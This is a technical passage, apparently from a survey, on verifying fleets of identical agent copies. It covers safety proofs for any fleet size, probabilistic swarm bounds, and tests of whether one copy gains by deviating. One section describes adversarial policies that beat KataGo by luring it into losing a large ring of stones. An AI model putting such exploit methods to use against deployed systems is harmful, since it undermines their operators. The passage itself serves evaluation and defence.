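Kouvaros and colleagues tested the method on a game in which a colony of agents needs a guard. Each agent has a health score from 0 to 4, starts at 3 and dies at 0. An agent that guards loses 2 points. An agent that rests gains 1 point if another agent is guarding, but loses 3 if none is. The neural network determines whether an agent volunteers to guard, and a volunteer may then guard or rest.

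The network had two hidden layers of four ReLUs each and took the agent's health as its only input. Kouvaros and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning in a colony of four agents that shared it. They then asked whether two given agents could both be alive after k steps in at least one run.

In a colony of two, both agents could survive two steps but not three. If A guards first, A's score becomes 1 and B's becomes 4. B then has to guard, which leaves both at 2. At the third step, an agent that guards dies, and if neither guards, both die. Every other choice kills an agent sooner.

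With three agents, survival became possible for all the periods tested, up to five steps. One way to achieve it is to take turns:

| Step | Guard | Health of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 3, 3, 3 |
| 1 | C | 4, 4, 1 |
| 2 | A | 2, 4, 2 |
| 3 | B | 3, 2, 3 |
| 4 | A | 1, 3, 4 |
| 5 | C | 2, 4, 2 |

The scores after step 5 are the same as after step 2, so the three agents could repeat steps 3 to 5 forever, as long as the network volunteers at health 3 and 4. For three, four and five steps, a colony of three was also large enough to simulate the abstract system. The emergence threshold is therefore three, and two given agents can also survive that many steps in any larger colony.

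The check of three agents took 0.5 seconds for four steps and 133 seconds for five. Direct checks of six agents, which the theorems make unnecessary, took 5 seconds for two steps and 18 for three, but timed out after an hour for four and five.

The universal property was that the given agents survive in every run. It failed after one step because the volunteers can all choose to rest, and then everyone loses 3 points and dies. Checking the abstract system was also slow. Four of the twelve checks timed out, and the longest one that finished took about 37 minutes.

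This failure arises partly because a universal property ignores probabilities. If each volunteer tossed a fair coin, nobody would guard at the first step 25% of the time in a colony of two and only about 0.1% of the time in a colony of ten, but the property would fail in both.

The experiment doesn't show how well the method works for realistic networks. Its network has a single input with five possible values, so a five-row table could replace it. The positive results also show only that survival is possible, which is much weaker than safety. The theorems cover any number of copies, but only for a limited number of steps. The method of Hosseini and colleagues can sometimes prove safety for unlimited time, but only for a given set of agents.

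### What the set of actions leaves out

In Kouvaros and colleagues' model, the copies and the environment respond the same way whether one copy or many take an action. The model therefore can't represent a shared radio channel, where a message gets through only if exactly one copy sends. If at least one copy stays silent, the set of actions is {send, stay silent} whether one copy sends or fifty do. The proof that large fleets simulate small ones also fails for this channel, because a copy that imitates a successful sender causes a collision.

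The same reason excludes the parking depot, budgets, queues and any other resource that runs out after a certain number of uses. The model also cannot represent a lock, because if one copy can reach some local state, a fleet with one more copy can have two there at the same time, with the extra copy imitating the first. So if a copy can enter the tunnel, a property such as "no two copies are ever in the tunnel" is false for large enough fleets.

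The 2016 train model avoids this problem because each copy sees the others' actions separately from its own. A train can tell whether another is entering at the same moment, but in the guarding game, an agent that is guarding cannot tell whether anyone else is. This small difference in the definition determines whether a fleet can share a resource safely and whether the general problem is decidable.

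A verifier can still include the radio channel by letting the environment determine arbitrarily whether a message gets through. Any safety proof then covers the real channel, because the model always allows the real outcome. But the proof cannot use the fact that a lone sender succeeds, so it will not show that messages ever arrive.

### Adding probabilities

*A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2019) adapts counter abstraction to copies whose actions have random outcomes. At each step, a copy acts alone or with the environment, the environment acts alone, or everyone acts together. An imaginary scheduler chooses who acts and which action they take, and chance decides the outcome. The goal is to find the highest probability of the bad event under any scheduler.

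As before, the abstract system tracks the copies that the property mentions and records which states the others occupy. Suppose that all the other copies are in state 0, and a copy that acts moves to state 1 with probability one half. Then, with probability one half, the set of occupied states changes from {0} to {0, 1} if other copies remain in state 0, or to {1} if the copy was the last one there. The abstract system does not record how many copies are in state 0, so it lets the scheduler choose between these two cases every time.

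The abstract system gives the scheduler more freedom than it has in any real fleet. If the probability of the bad event is at most x in the abstract system, it is also at most x in every fleet with more copies than the property mentions. The verifier can check the smallest fleets directly. If the probability exceeds x in the abstract system, the result is inconclusive, because some of that system's runs would need an unlimited supply of copies. The method therefore cannot verify protocols that work only in finite fleets.

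Lomuscio and Pirovano applied the method to robots that search for food and carry it back to a nest. They proved that, for any number of robots, the probability of delivering two units of food within six time steps is at most 50%. Each time step is a single action, usually by one robot. A hundred robots working in parallel would complete many time steps while one robot working alone completed one, so the bound does not apply to six seconds or six rounds of real work.

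Lomuscio and Pirovano, in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (2022), allow several types of agent. In one of their examples, adding copies makes a fleet less safe. Some robots have noisy position sensors, stop when their readings indicate that they have reached a target, and signal the robots without sensors to stop as well. Each extra robot with a sensor might signal too early, so the probability that a robot without one stops in the wrong place rises with the number of robots that have sensors. The abstract system gives a maximum probability of 100%, so no useful limit holds for all sizes of this fleet.

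In another example, transmitters and jammers share four channels. A message gets through with probability 0.8 on a clear channel and 0.3 on a jammed one, and the receiver accepts at most one message per round. For any number of transmitters and jammers, the probability that fewer than six messages get through in 25 rounds is at most 19.35%. This equals the probability of fewer than six successes in 25 attempts with a success rate of 0.3, so the worst case is equivalent to one jammed attempt in every round. With 45 rounds, the upper bound falls to 0.26%.

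Extra transmitters do no harm in that example because simultaneous messages do not collide. The running example, where messages do collide, also fits Lomuscio and Pirovano's model, because copies can report to the environment one at a time and the environment only has to record whether none, one, or more than one has reported. But the result could not show that three copies meet the 5% limit. With a fixed sending probability, very large fleets almost always have collisions, so the abstract system would give a maximum collision probability of 100%.

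The policy of sending with probability 1/n does not fit the model, because the agent template cannot change with n. The formula from the first section proves more about the channel than the automated method can.

The size of the abstract system may also grow exponentially with the number of states each copy has. In the jamming example, the case with 14 messages and 45 rounds had about 1.1 million states and took just under five minutes. Lomuscio and Pirovano knew of no cutoff results for systems with probabilities.

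### Working backwards from the bad event

Felli and colleagues' method treats the fleet as a list of unlimited length, with one entry for each copy, and describes the bad event with a formula such as "there are two different copies in the restricted area". This formula covers fleets of every size because it places no conditions on the other copies. The method needs neither a cutoff nor a summary of occupied states.

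The verifier works backwards from the bad event, as ReBAR did in the last section. It calculates a formula for all the situations that could lead to the bad event in one step, then in two steps, and so on. After each step, an SMT solver (a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true) makes two checks. If a starting situation satisfies the formula, the system is unsafe for some number of copies. If none does and the latest step added no new situations, the system is safe for any number of copies.

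In Felli and colleagues' example, robots attack a position defended by a cannon and must pass through waypoint A or B to reach it. The cannon blocks A with an electromagnetic pulse and fires at B whenever robots are there. If each shot destroys every robot at B, this defence works against any number of attackers. If each shot is only guaranteed to destroy one robot, one of two robots that arrive at B together may get through. When the verifier works backwards from "a robot is at the target", its formula therefore has to include a second robot, the one the cannon hits. The verifier does not need the number of robots required for an attack as an input.

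The backward search may run forever, and must do so for some systems if the problem is undecidable. Felli and colleagues prove that it always ends if the rules for actions and the description of the bad event satisfy a condition they call locality. An engineer can check this condition before running the search by looking at how the rules are written. The copies in their framework have finitely many local states and follow explicit rules, so an engineer would first have to translate a neural policy into such rules.

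### Copies that react only to their neighbours

For robots that move in space, distance can replace a cutoff. In Zhang and colleagues' barrier theorem from the last section, each robot's safety condition depends only on that robot and the neighbours within its sensing radius. If the condition holds for every arrangement of neighbours, it holds throughout a fleet of any size.

The number of neighbours is limited because robots take up space. Suppose each robot is a disc 1 metre across and senses others whose centres are within 3 metres. The robot and its neighbours all fit inside a circle with a radius of 3.5 metres, which has 49 times the area of one robot. If none of them overlap, a robot can have at most 48 neighbours. A verifier can therefore cover fleets of any size by checking neighbourhoods of 0 to 48 robots.

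Checking 48 neighbours at once is still far beyond the verifiers in the last section. The argument also requires the bad event to be local, like a collision between two robots. It would not detect that the 101st robot at the depot has nowhere to park, because that robot may have plenty of space around it.

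## Checking that no single copy gains by deviating

The safety proofs in the last two sections assume that every copy follows the shared policy. But a customer who controls one copy may be able to earn more by changing that copy's policy. To check, the verifier keeps the other n − 1 copies on the shared policy, computes what the remaining copy would earn with its best response, and subtracts what it would earn by complying. The largest such difference is the gap defined in the first section.

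If the copies are interchangeable, one test covers them all. A fleet with a coordinator and nine interchangeable workers needs two.

### Ten selfish copies on the shared channel

Suppose that each of ten copies on the radio channel works for a different customer and earns 1 whenever one of its own messages gets through. The shared policy is to send with probability 0.1 at every step. If nine copies follow it and the tenth sends with probability q, the tenth expects to earn

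q × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.387q

per step, since its message gets through only if the other nine are silent. It earns 0.039 by complying and 0.387 by sending at every step. Sending at every step is its best response, because the reward rises with q and nothing that happened earlier helps to predict what the others will do next. The gain is 0.349 per step, so the policy is not an equilibrium.

The channel still delivers a message on 38.7% of steps, but every message now comes from the deviating copy. An operator who monitored only total throughput would see no change.

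In this game, the only sending probability that passes the test is 1, which is also the worst. If all ten copies send at every step, every message collides, and no copy can gain by sending less often because its remaining messages would still collide. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that an equilibrium is useful to any of the copies.

A small gain can be misleading too. With p = 0.1, the result depends on the size of the fleet:

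| Copies | Reward for complying | Reward for always sending | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.387 | 0.349 |
| 100 | 0.000003 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 |

With a tolerance of 0.001, the fleet of 100 passes even though a deviator would get ten times as many messages through as a copy that complied. It passes because the channel is so congested that almost nothing gets through. The verifier should therefore report the gain alongside the reward for complying.

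An operator can change the incentive by imposing a penalty c on each attempt. The tenth copy's expected payoff is then q(0.387 − c). With a penalty of 0.387, this is zero for every q, so sending with probability 0.1 becomes an equilibrium. If the penalty is 0.01 too low, a copy that always sends earns 0.01 and one that complies earns 0.001, so deviating gains only 0.009. The right penalty depends on the number of copies, and for two copies it would be 0.9.

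### What the deviator has to work out

The best response was easy to find because the other nine copies have no memory. When the other copies have memory, a deviator may be able to work out what they remember and use it.

Suppose two copies share the channel, and each tosses a coin at the start to decide whether to send on odd or even steps. Each learns whether its own messages get through. A delivered message adds 1 to the sender's reward, and every attempt subtracts 0.2. If the copies choose different steps, each earns an average of 0.4 per step. If they choose the same steps, they collide every time and each loses an average of 0.1 per step. A copy that complies therefore has an expected reward of 0.15 per step.

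A deviator can do better by sending at step 1 and watching the result. If its message collides, the other copy is using the odd steps, so the deviator moves to the even ones. If the message gets through, the deviator stays with the odd ones. From then on it earns 0.4 per step, a gain of 0.25. A deviator without memory, which sends with a fixed probability, can earn at most 0.3. A verifier who tried only memoryless deviations would therefore estimate the gain at 0.15, which is two fifths less than the true gain.

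The deviator faces a POMDP whose hidden state includes the other copies' memories. You, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP*, show how to construct it when the others run finite-state controllers. The state is e = (s, k₋ᵢ, oᵢ), where s is the state of the world, k₋ᵢ lists the memory states of all the other copies, and oᵢ is the deviator's latest observation. At each step:

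1. Each of the other copies chooses its action from its memory state, and the deviator chooses aᵢ.
2. The world moves to a new state s′ and produces an observation for every copy.
3. The other copies update their memories.
4. The deviator receives its own observation and nothing else.

If the other copies' choice of action is deterministic, the probability of moving from e to e′ is

Pr(e′ | e, aᵢ) = Σ P(s′, o | s, a) × ∏ η(k′ⱼ | kⱼ, oⱼ),

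where η gives the probability of each memory update, the product runs over the other copies, and the sum runs over everything they might have observed. The deviator keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible e, and revises it after every observation. In the example with odd and even steps, the belief starts at one half for each and becomes certain after the first message.

You et al. developed this method for agents with a common reward, but it works just as well when rewards differ, because only the deviator's reward enters the problem. An earlier method put the other agents' complete observation histories into the hidden state, so the number of states grew exponentially with time. With controllers, the number stays fixed, though it can still be large. Ten copies with ten memory states each, in a world with five states, give the deviator 5 × 10⁹ combinations of the world state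 and the other nine copies' memory states to consider. If those nine copies are interchangeable, symmetry reduction cuts this to 5 × C(18, 9) = 243,100.

You et al. use the construction to search for equilibria. They replace one agent's controller with a best response, then the next agent's, and stop when a full round brings no improvement, so the final round serves as the deviation test. Their solver is approximate and has a time limit, so a round without improvement may only mean that the solver failed to find one. Numerical error can also hide a gain. If an iterative calculation of a policy's value stops once the largest change falls below θ, the result can still be wrong by up to θ/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor that discounts each later step. With θ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, that bound is 0.1.

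### The cost of an exact answer

Liu and Zhang note that solving a POMDP over a limited number of steps can be PSPACE-complete. Such a problem can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially with the input size, but every known algorithm may take exponential time. The input here is the deviator's POMDP, which may be exponentially larger than the description of the fleet.

If the number of steps is unlimited, it is undecidable in general whether some strategy earns more than a given amount. Discounting makes an approximate answer possible because distant rewards add little to the total. With rewards of at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99, everything after step 917 adds less than 0.01, so the verifier can stop there and add 0.01 to the tolerance. *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) bounds a related error that arises when agents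 use only a recent window of their history.

Bouyer and colleagues study the problem of finding a symmetric equilibrium. In their games each player either meets its goal or does not. The goals are formulas of linear temporal logic, a language for statements about time such as "every request is eventually granted". They prove that:

- deciding whether a symmetric equilibrium exists is EXPSPACE-complete if the number of players is fixed and their memory is bounded, which means that it can require exponential memory;
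- the problem is undecidable for three or more players without a bound on memory;
- it is also undecidable whether a single strategy exists that is an equilibrium for every number of players, even if the players have no memory.

These results do not show that checking a given policy is as hard. To find an equilibrium, their algorithm guesses a strategy, stores it, and then checks it. A stored strategy needs an entry for every configuration of the fleet, which means almost ten million entries for ten copies with five local states each. A deployed policy already exists as a network, so the verifier does not need to guess a strategy or store it in this form. It only has to take each player that misses its goal, keep all the others on the policy, and search for moves that would let that player reach its goal. Nothing in these games is random, so the player can plan its moves in advance without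 observing anything. The search may still take exponential time, but it needs to hold only a few configurations in memory at once.

Checking one given policy for every fleet size is also undecidable, but for a different reason. Suppose the copies in the last section's fleet, which simulates a two-counter machine, have no choice of action until the program stops. Each copy can then take a prize that the shared policy leaves untouched. The policy is therefore an equilibrium for every fleet size exactly when the program never stops, and no algorithm can decide that for every program.

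Rajasekaran and Vardi (2026), in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, study games with chance and a fixed number of steps, in which each agent wants to reach one of its goal states. They prove that checking whether given strategies form a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm for it takes exponential time in some cases.

They also prove that checking a subgame-perfect equilibrium is in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe makes it easier than checking a Nash equilibrium. This is surprising because subgame perfection is the stronger condition. It requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including those that would never occur if everyone complied.

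The stronger condition, subgame perfection, is easier to check because a single wrong choice is enough to refute it. Suppose an agent can win a prize by pressing two buttons in turn, and its strategy is to press neither. From the start, changing either choice alone earns nothing, so the verifier has to consider changing both. But if the agent has already pressed the first button, pressing the second wins the prize, and this one change proves that the strategy is not subgame-perfect.

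Rajasekaran and Vardi show that such a history always exists if a strategy fails. They work backwards from the last step until they reach a state where the strategy's choice is not optimal. All later choices are optimal, so correcting this one choice improves the agent's chance of reaching its goal. An algorithm can guess the state and the better action, then compare the two probabilities one digit at a time without writing them out in full.

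A Nash check has no such shortcut, because it counts only gains measured from the starting state. A profitable deviation may have to change the agent's choices in exponentially many states, even if no single change helps on its own. The algorithm therefore builds the deviator's whole decision problem and solves it.

A verifier can try the subgame-perfect check first, since any policy that passes is also a Nash equilibrium. A policy that fails may still be a Nash equilibrium, because the failure may occur only after histories that no deviator would profit from reaching.

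These results do not carry over directly to a fleet with partial observations, because Rajasekaran and Vardi's agents see the state of the game at every step. The deviator can also work out the other agents' memories, which depend only on the states that everyone has seen, so it faces an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), in which nothing relevant is hidden. Rajasekaran and Vardi leave open the case where agents update their memories at random and cannot observe one another's memories.

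Sharing information can also make equilibria easier to find. Liu and Zhang show that agents can find an approximate equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential, if they share part of their histories and their observations reveal enough about the state. This result applies to games where all agents have the same interests and to two-player games where the agents' interests are directly opposed. For games with mixed interests, which include most fleets that serve different customers, the result is for correlated equilibria, a weaker kind in which agents may coordinate through shared random signals.

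### Training a deviator

When the exact calculation is too large, the verifier can freeze all but one of the copies and use reinforcement learning to train the remaining one to maximize its reward.

This check measures exploitability, which *ApproxED* (2023) describes as how much players can benefit from unilaterally changing their strategy. Calculating it exactly requires going through the whole tree of possible games. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues instead trained an approximate best response using search and reinforcement learning. Their estimate converged to the exact value in small games, and in large games the method learned to exploit both weak and strong agents, including one trained with AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for learning board games by self-play.

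A trained deviator gives only a lower bound on the possible gain, because a better deviator may exist. If training on the channel with ten copies produces a deviator that sends half the time, it earns 0.194 per step. This proves that a copy can gain at least 0.155, but the largest possible gain is 0.349. If training gets stuck and the deviator sends with probability 0.1, the estimated gain is zero, and the verifier has learned nothing about the policy.

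A tester who trains twenty deviators and reports the highest score is likely to overstate the lower bound, because that score partly reflects luck. The tester therefore needs to score the winner again on fresh test runs, and to measure the complying copy's reward under the same conditions, with the same number of copies and the same traffic.

The Go program KataGo learned by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did, and reached a superhuman level, but it failed this test badly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo and won more than 97% of games. Two copies of KataGo would each win half their games on average, so the adversary gained at least 0.47 wins per game by deviating.

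The adversaries did not play Go well. They led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not detect the danger until too late. Human experts learned to use the attack without a computer's help, and it also worked on other superhuman programs that the adversaries had never played.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that the new version never lost to the original adversary. But after they trained that adversary further against the new version, using 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence, the adversary won 92% of games. They also found an unrelated attack in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo used a moderate amount of search.

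Tseng and colleagues then tried to exhaust the possible attacks by training an adversary, training KataGo to resist it, and repeating this for nine rounds. The final version usually beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games against it. They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which mainly processes local patterns, with a transformer, but similar attacks beat that too.

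With the network design ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter the situations that would expose its mistakes. Fleets of identical agents often learn in much the same way, because each copy trains with and against others running the same policy.

The Go results also show why verifiers need a new deviator for every version of a policy. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed convolutional and transformer layers and cut the known attack's probability of success from 70% to 24% on 24 recorded games. They did not train a new adversary against their network, so the result gives little evidence of how much one could gain. Tseng and colleagues' experience suggests that a new adversary could gain a lot.

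If nobody finds a profitable deviation, the tester can still report how hard they searched. Tseng and colleagues use the computing power needed to train a successful adversary as one measure of robustness. For a fleet, a tester might report that no deviator trained with 10% of the policy's own training budget gained more than 0.02 per step. This result is useful against customers with small budgets, but it doesn't bound what other deviators could gain.

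### Proving that the gain is small

Certifying an equilibrium requires an upper bound on the deviator's reward. One way to get this bound is to assume that the deviator knows the full state of the world and the other copies' memories. Its POMDP then becomes an MDP, which can be solved in time polynomial in the number of states. Extra information never reduces the best possible reward, so the optimal reward in the MDP is an upper bound for the real deviator, which knows less.

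In the example with odd and even steps, a deviator that knew the other copy's choice from the start would earn 0.4 per step. A real deviator earns the same after its first message, so the bound is almost exact. But if a copy earns 1 for correctly guessing a hidden number from 1 to 10, an informed deviator earns 1 and a real one averages 0.1, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

POMDP solvers can estimate the best reward more closely by calculating an upper and a lower bound on it and narrowing the gap between them. SARSOP, the solver that You and colleagues use, works this way. To certify a policy, the verifier subtracts the reward for complying from the upper bound, which gives a limit on how much a copy could gain by deviating. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) applies the same idea to two players with opposed interests. Its algorithm stops when the two bounds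 are within ε of each other, and then neither player can gain more than ε by deviating.

These methods need a finite number of states. Auctions are harder because a bidder's private value for an item, and its bid, can be any number in a range. Auctions matter for fleets because copies may bid against one another for computing time or road space, each knowing only what its own customer would pay. *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification* (Bosshard, Bünz and colleagues, 2018) bounds the gain from deviating for every possible value by checking only a finite number of them.

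They first warn against what they call false precision. If an algorithm allows only bids of zero, it will report a perfect equilibrium, because no allowed bid does better. Verification therefore has to consider all bids, including those that the search for a policy left out.

Suppose two copies, each acting for a different customer, bid for an hour of server time, and the higher bidder wins and pays its bid. Each customer's value for the hour is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The second copy bids half its customer's value, so a bid b of up to 0.5 by the first copy wins with probability 2b. If the first copy's customer values the hour at v, the expected gain from bidding b is 2b(v − b), which is highest at b = v/2, where it equals v²/2.

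Now suppose that the first copy rounds its value down to a multiple of 0.1 before halving it. For any value from 0.5 up to 0.6 it bids 0.25, wins half the time and expects 0.5(v − 0.25). The verifier compares this with the best response at both ends of the interval:

| Value | Best response earns | Bid of 0.25 earns | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.180 | 0.175 | 0.005 |

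These two comparisons prove that the loss is at most 0.005 for every value in between. For a fixed bid, the chance of winning and the expected payment do not depend on v, so the expected reward is a straight line in v. The best response follows the highest of these lines, which forms a curve that bends upwards and never rises above the straight line joining its two ends. The copy's loss therefore cannot exceed the gap between that joining line and the line for its actual bid. Because both are straight, the gap is greatest at one end of the interval. The other nine intervals give the same maximum, so ε = 0.005 covers every value from 0 to 1.

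Bosshard and colleagues tested the method on auctions with three bidders and two goods. With 8,192 points, the upper bound and a lower bound computed from the same points differed by no more than rounding error. They also found approximate equilibria with six bidders and eight goods. But when a bidder has separate values for several packages of goods, the grid needs several dimensions, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of packages.

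The straight lines depend on the bidders' values being independent. If a high value for one customer makes high values for others more likely, the first copy's chance of winning with a fixed bid changes with v, and the proof fails. Eight of the 16 small auctions that Bosshard and colleagues studied had this problem, so they only estimated ε for those. The problem is likely to be common in fleets, since copies on the same street or in the same market observe related things.

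The method also needs the best response at each grid point, which Bosshard and colleagues calculated with random sampling and a local search. If the search missed a better bid, the supposed upper bound would be too low. In *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions*, Pieroth and Sandholm (2024) point out that the theory doesn't account for errors from the sampling or the search, and they developed a method that accounts for both.

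Pieroth and Sandholm start with N samples of the bidders' values and bids. They calculate how much an agent would have gained on average from the best alternative bid on a finite grid, then add an allowance for sampling error and another for bids between grid points. With rewards between −1 and 1, the allowance for sampling error is

4√((2d/N) ln(eN/d)) + 2√((2/N) ln(2n/δ)),

where n is the number of bidders, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and d measures how complicated the auction's reward function is. With ten bidders, δ = 0.05 and d = 2, this comes to 0.32 for 10,000 samples and 0.037 for a million. Certifying a small ε can therefore take a great deal of data, even if no tested bid shows a gain.

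Bids between grid points matter because a slightly higher bid can turn a loss into a win. If half of all rival bids are exactly 0.25, a bid of 0.251 beats them, but the nearest bids on a grid with steps of 0.1 are 0.2, which loses, and 0.3, which is higher than necessary. Pieroth and Sandholm therefore require rival bids to be spread out, so that few samples switch from a loss to a win between any given pair of neighbouring grid points. They guarantee this by assuming that bids rise with value neither too slowly nor too quickly. A budget limit breaks this assumption if it makes many customers' copies bid the same maximum.

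The bound holds for every value an agent might have when the agents' values are independent, but only on average when the values are related. In the related case, a copy may therefore still be able to gain a lot in rare situations. For example, a copy that can gain 1 by deviating in one situation out of a hundred, and nothing in the rest, gains only 0.01 on average, but its customer has good reason to change what the copy does in that one situation.

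The method needs only samples of the policy's bids, so the size of the network that produces them does not matter. In principle, it could certify bids from a language model, which is far too large for the proofs in earlier sections. But if the model often bid round numbers, its bids would cluster in a way that the method cannot handle.

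## Copies with a common goal and changes made to several copies at once

In the last section, copies on the radio channel gained by deviating because each worked for a different customer. Suppose instead that all ten work for one operator, who earns 1 whenever any message gets through. Nine of them send with probability 0.1 and the tenth sends with probability q. The chance of a delivery is then

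q × 0.9⁹ + (1 − q) × 9 × 0.1 × 0.9⁸.

The first term covers the case where the tenth copy sends and the others are silent. The second covers the case where the tenth is silent and exactly one other copy sends. Since 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, the total is 0.9⁹, or 0.387, whatever q is. The tenth copy can comply, always send or never send without changing the delivery rate, so the policy that failed the deviation test with selfish copies now passes it.

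The ten copies would still do much better if one designated copy always sent and the other nine stayed silent, because a message would then get through at every step. Changing only one copy does not bring the fleet any closer to that result.

### Why a shared optimum resists single deviations

Emmons, Oesterheld, Critch, Conitzer and Russell, whose coin-tossing taxis appeared in the first section, proved a general rule of which the channel is an example. They consider games in which all agents receive the same payoff, and strategies that are symmetric, meaning that interchangeable agents use the same one. A symmetric strategy is a local optimum if the agents cannot raise their payoff by all making the same small change to their action probabilities. Their first theorem shows that every such local optimum is a Nash equilibrium. So if no small change made by all the copies together raises the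 payoff, then no change made by one copy alone, however large, raises it either.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one copy could raise the payoff by switching to some action. Now suppose every copy switches to that action with a small probability e and otherwise follows the old policy. With n copies, the chance that exactly one switches is about ne, and the chance that two or more do is at most n²e²/2. When exactly one switches, the payoff rises on average. When several switch, it may fall badly, but for small enough e this is too rare to outweigh the gain. The fleet can therefore improve with a small shared change, so it was not at a local optimum.

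On the channel, the best sending probability for all the copies to share is 0.1. If they send with probability 0.05 instead, a message gets through on 31.5% of steps, and one copy could double that by always sending. Suppose each copy independently has a 0.01 chance on each step of switching from its usual rule to sending for certain. Exactly one copy switches on 9.1% of steps and two or more on 0.4%, and messages get through on 34.3% of steps. The chance of switching has to be small, because if it were one half, messages would get through on less than 1% of steps.

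The theorem also covers fleets with roles or partial symmetry. Emmons and colleagues give the example of four robot butlers at the corners of a square, each holding food or drink. The group of guests at each corner can reach the butler there and the two at adjacent corners. The operator earns 0 for a group without drink, 1 for a group with only drink, and 2 for a group with both. If all four butlers share a policy, the best one is to hold drink with probability 2 − √2, or about 59%, and the operator earns an average of 1.66 per group. If only butlers at opposite corners have to share a policy, one pair can hold food and the other drink, and the operator earns 2 for every group. Both arrangements are equilibria.

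The converse of the theorem is false. In the last section's example, ten copies all send at every step. This is an equilibrium here too, yet the copies would all do better if they all sent less often.

Small differences between the copies' goals weaken the guarantee only slightly. If each copy's payoff is within ε of the common one, no copy can gain more than 2ε by deviating. The guarantee also weakens gradually when the strategy is only close to a local optimum, though the bound can be very loose. For example, if the ten copies send with probability 0.101 instead of 0.1, the bound on the gain is 0.04, but the true gain is about 0.0004.

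Emmons and colleagues extend the result to several teams, such as competing taxi companies, as long as the teams are in equilibrium with one another. Such an equilibrium may not exist. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a footballer who chooses a side twice before a penalty kick but forgets her first choice before making the second. She can score only if the two choices match. If she always picks the same side, the goalkeeper dives there. If she tosses a coin each time, her choices often differ, and she would do better to stick to one side. Two team-mates who each made one of the choices without communicating would have the same problem.

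### Small changes to several copies

Emmons and colleagues' second theorem covers small changes made to several copies at once, where each copy may change differently. In a non-degenerate game, a symmetric local optimum remains a local optimum under such changes if and only if it is deterministic.

The channel policy is random, so it fails this test. If copy 1 raises its sending probability to 0.2 and copy 2 lowers its own to zero, deliveries rise from 38.7% to 39.2%. Either change alone would have no effect on deliveries.

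A copy that randomizes at an equilibrium is indifferent between the actions it chooses from, so shifting its probabilities alone doesn't change the expected payoff. But some combination of shifts by several copies will raise it. With a deterministic policy, a small chance of one copy deviating usually lowers the expected payoff, and this loss outweighs any gain from the much rarer event of two copies deviating together.

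The non-degeneracy condition excludes ties that would invalidate this reasoning. A deterministic equilibrium meets the condition if at most one copy is indifferent between its action and another. A randomized equilibrium meets it if the copies' random draws affect the payoff. Emmons and colleagues state the theorem for games in which every equilibrium meets the condition, but the proof requires it only for the equilibrium in question.

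They illustrate a stable case with ten robots that earn 1 if all choose action a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the rest choose c. Copies that share a policy do better by choosing a. If each tried for the higher reward by choosing b with probability 0.1 and c otherwise, they would succeed only 38.7% of the time, the same rate as in the channel example. If just one robot switches from a, the reward falls to zero, so small joint changes don't help either.

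To estimate how common the unstable kind is, Emmons and colleagues generated 100 games for each combination of two to five players and two to five actions. Finding the optimum is NP-hard, so they ran two local search methods ten times each and kept the best result. In games with random payoffs, the best shared strategy was mixed, and therefore unstable, 36% to 60% of the time, depending on the combination. In games designed to reward players for choosing the same action, it was never mixed.

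Games with random payoffs are not a sample of real fleets, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often a deployed policy is unstable. The difference between the two types of game is more useful, because it suggests that instability mainly affects fleets whose identical copies must randomize to divide work.

### Copies in unequal positions

Real copies rarely start in equal positions. For example, one car may begin at the airport and another downtown. Emmons and colleagues handle this with a "veil of ignorance", an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. The designer chooses one policy before knowing which copy will get which position, and each copy is equally likely to get each position. The policy is then a plan that covers every position, and the game of choosing plans is symmetric even if the vehicles and the map are not.

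In one example, two robots on the same team want a resource that only one can use. Each robot privately knows whether its need is high, making the resource worth 6, or low, making it worth 4, and the two are equally likely. If both robots are cautious, one gets the resource at random. If only one is aggressive, that one gets it. If both are aggressive, they destroy it. The best shared plan is for each robot to be cautious when its need is low and aggressive with probability 1/6 when its need is high.

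This plan earns the team 5.04 on average. (The paper gives 4.28, which must be an arithmetic error, since two robots that are always cautious earn 5.) The team earns 5.25 if the first robot is aggressive only when its need is high and the second is never aggressive. Reaching 5.25 requires changing both robots' plans, because the shared plan is an equilibrium.

The veil applies only to deviators who have no more information about a copy's position than is available to the policy. Suppose one taxi has a permit only for the business district and the other only for the residential area, and each area has one group waiting. If the permits are not available to the policy and each taxi's area is chosen by coin toss, the taxis complete one trip on average. Changing one taxi without knowing its permit doesn't help, but a mechanic who reads the permit and sends that taxi to the right area raises the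 average to 1.5.

### What training has to reach

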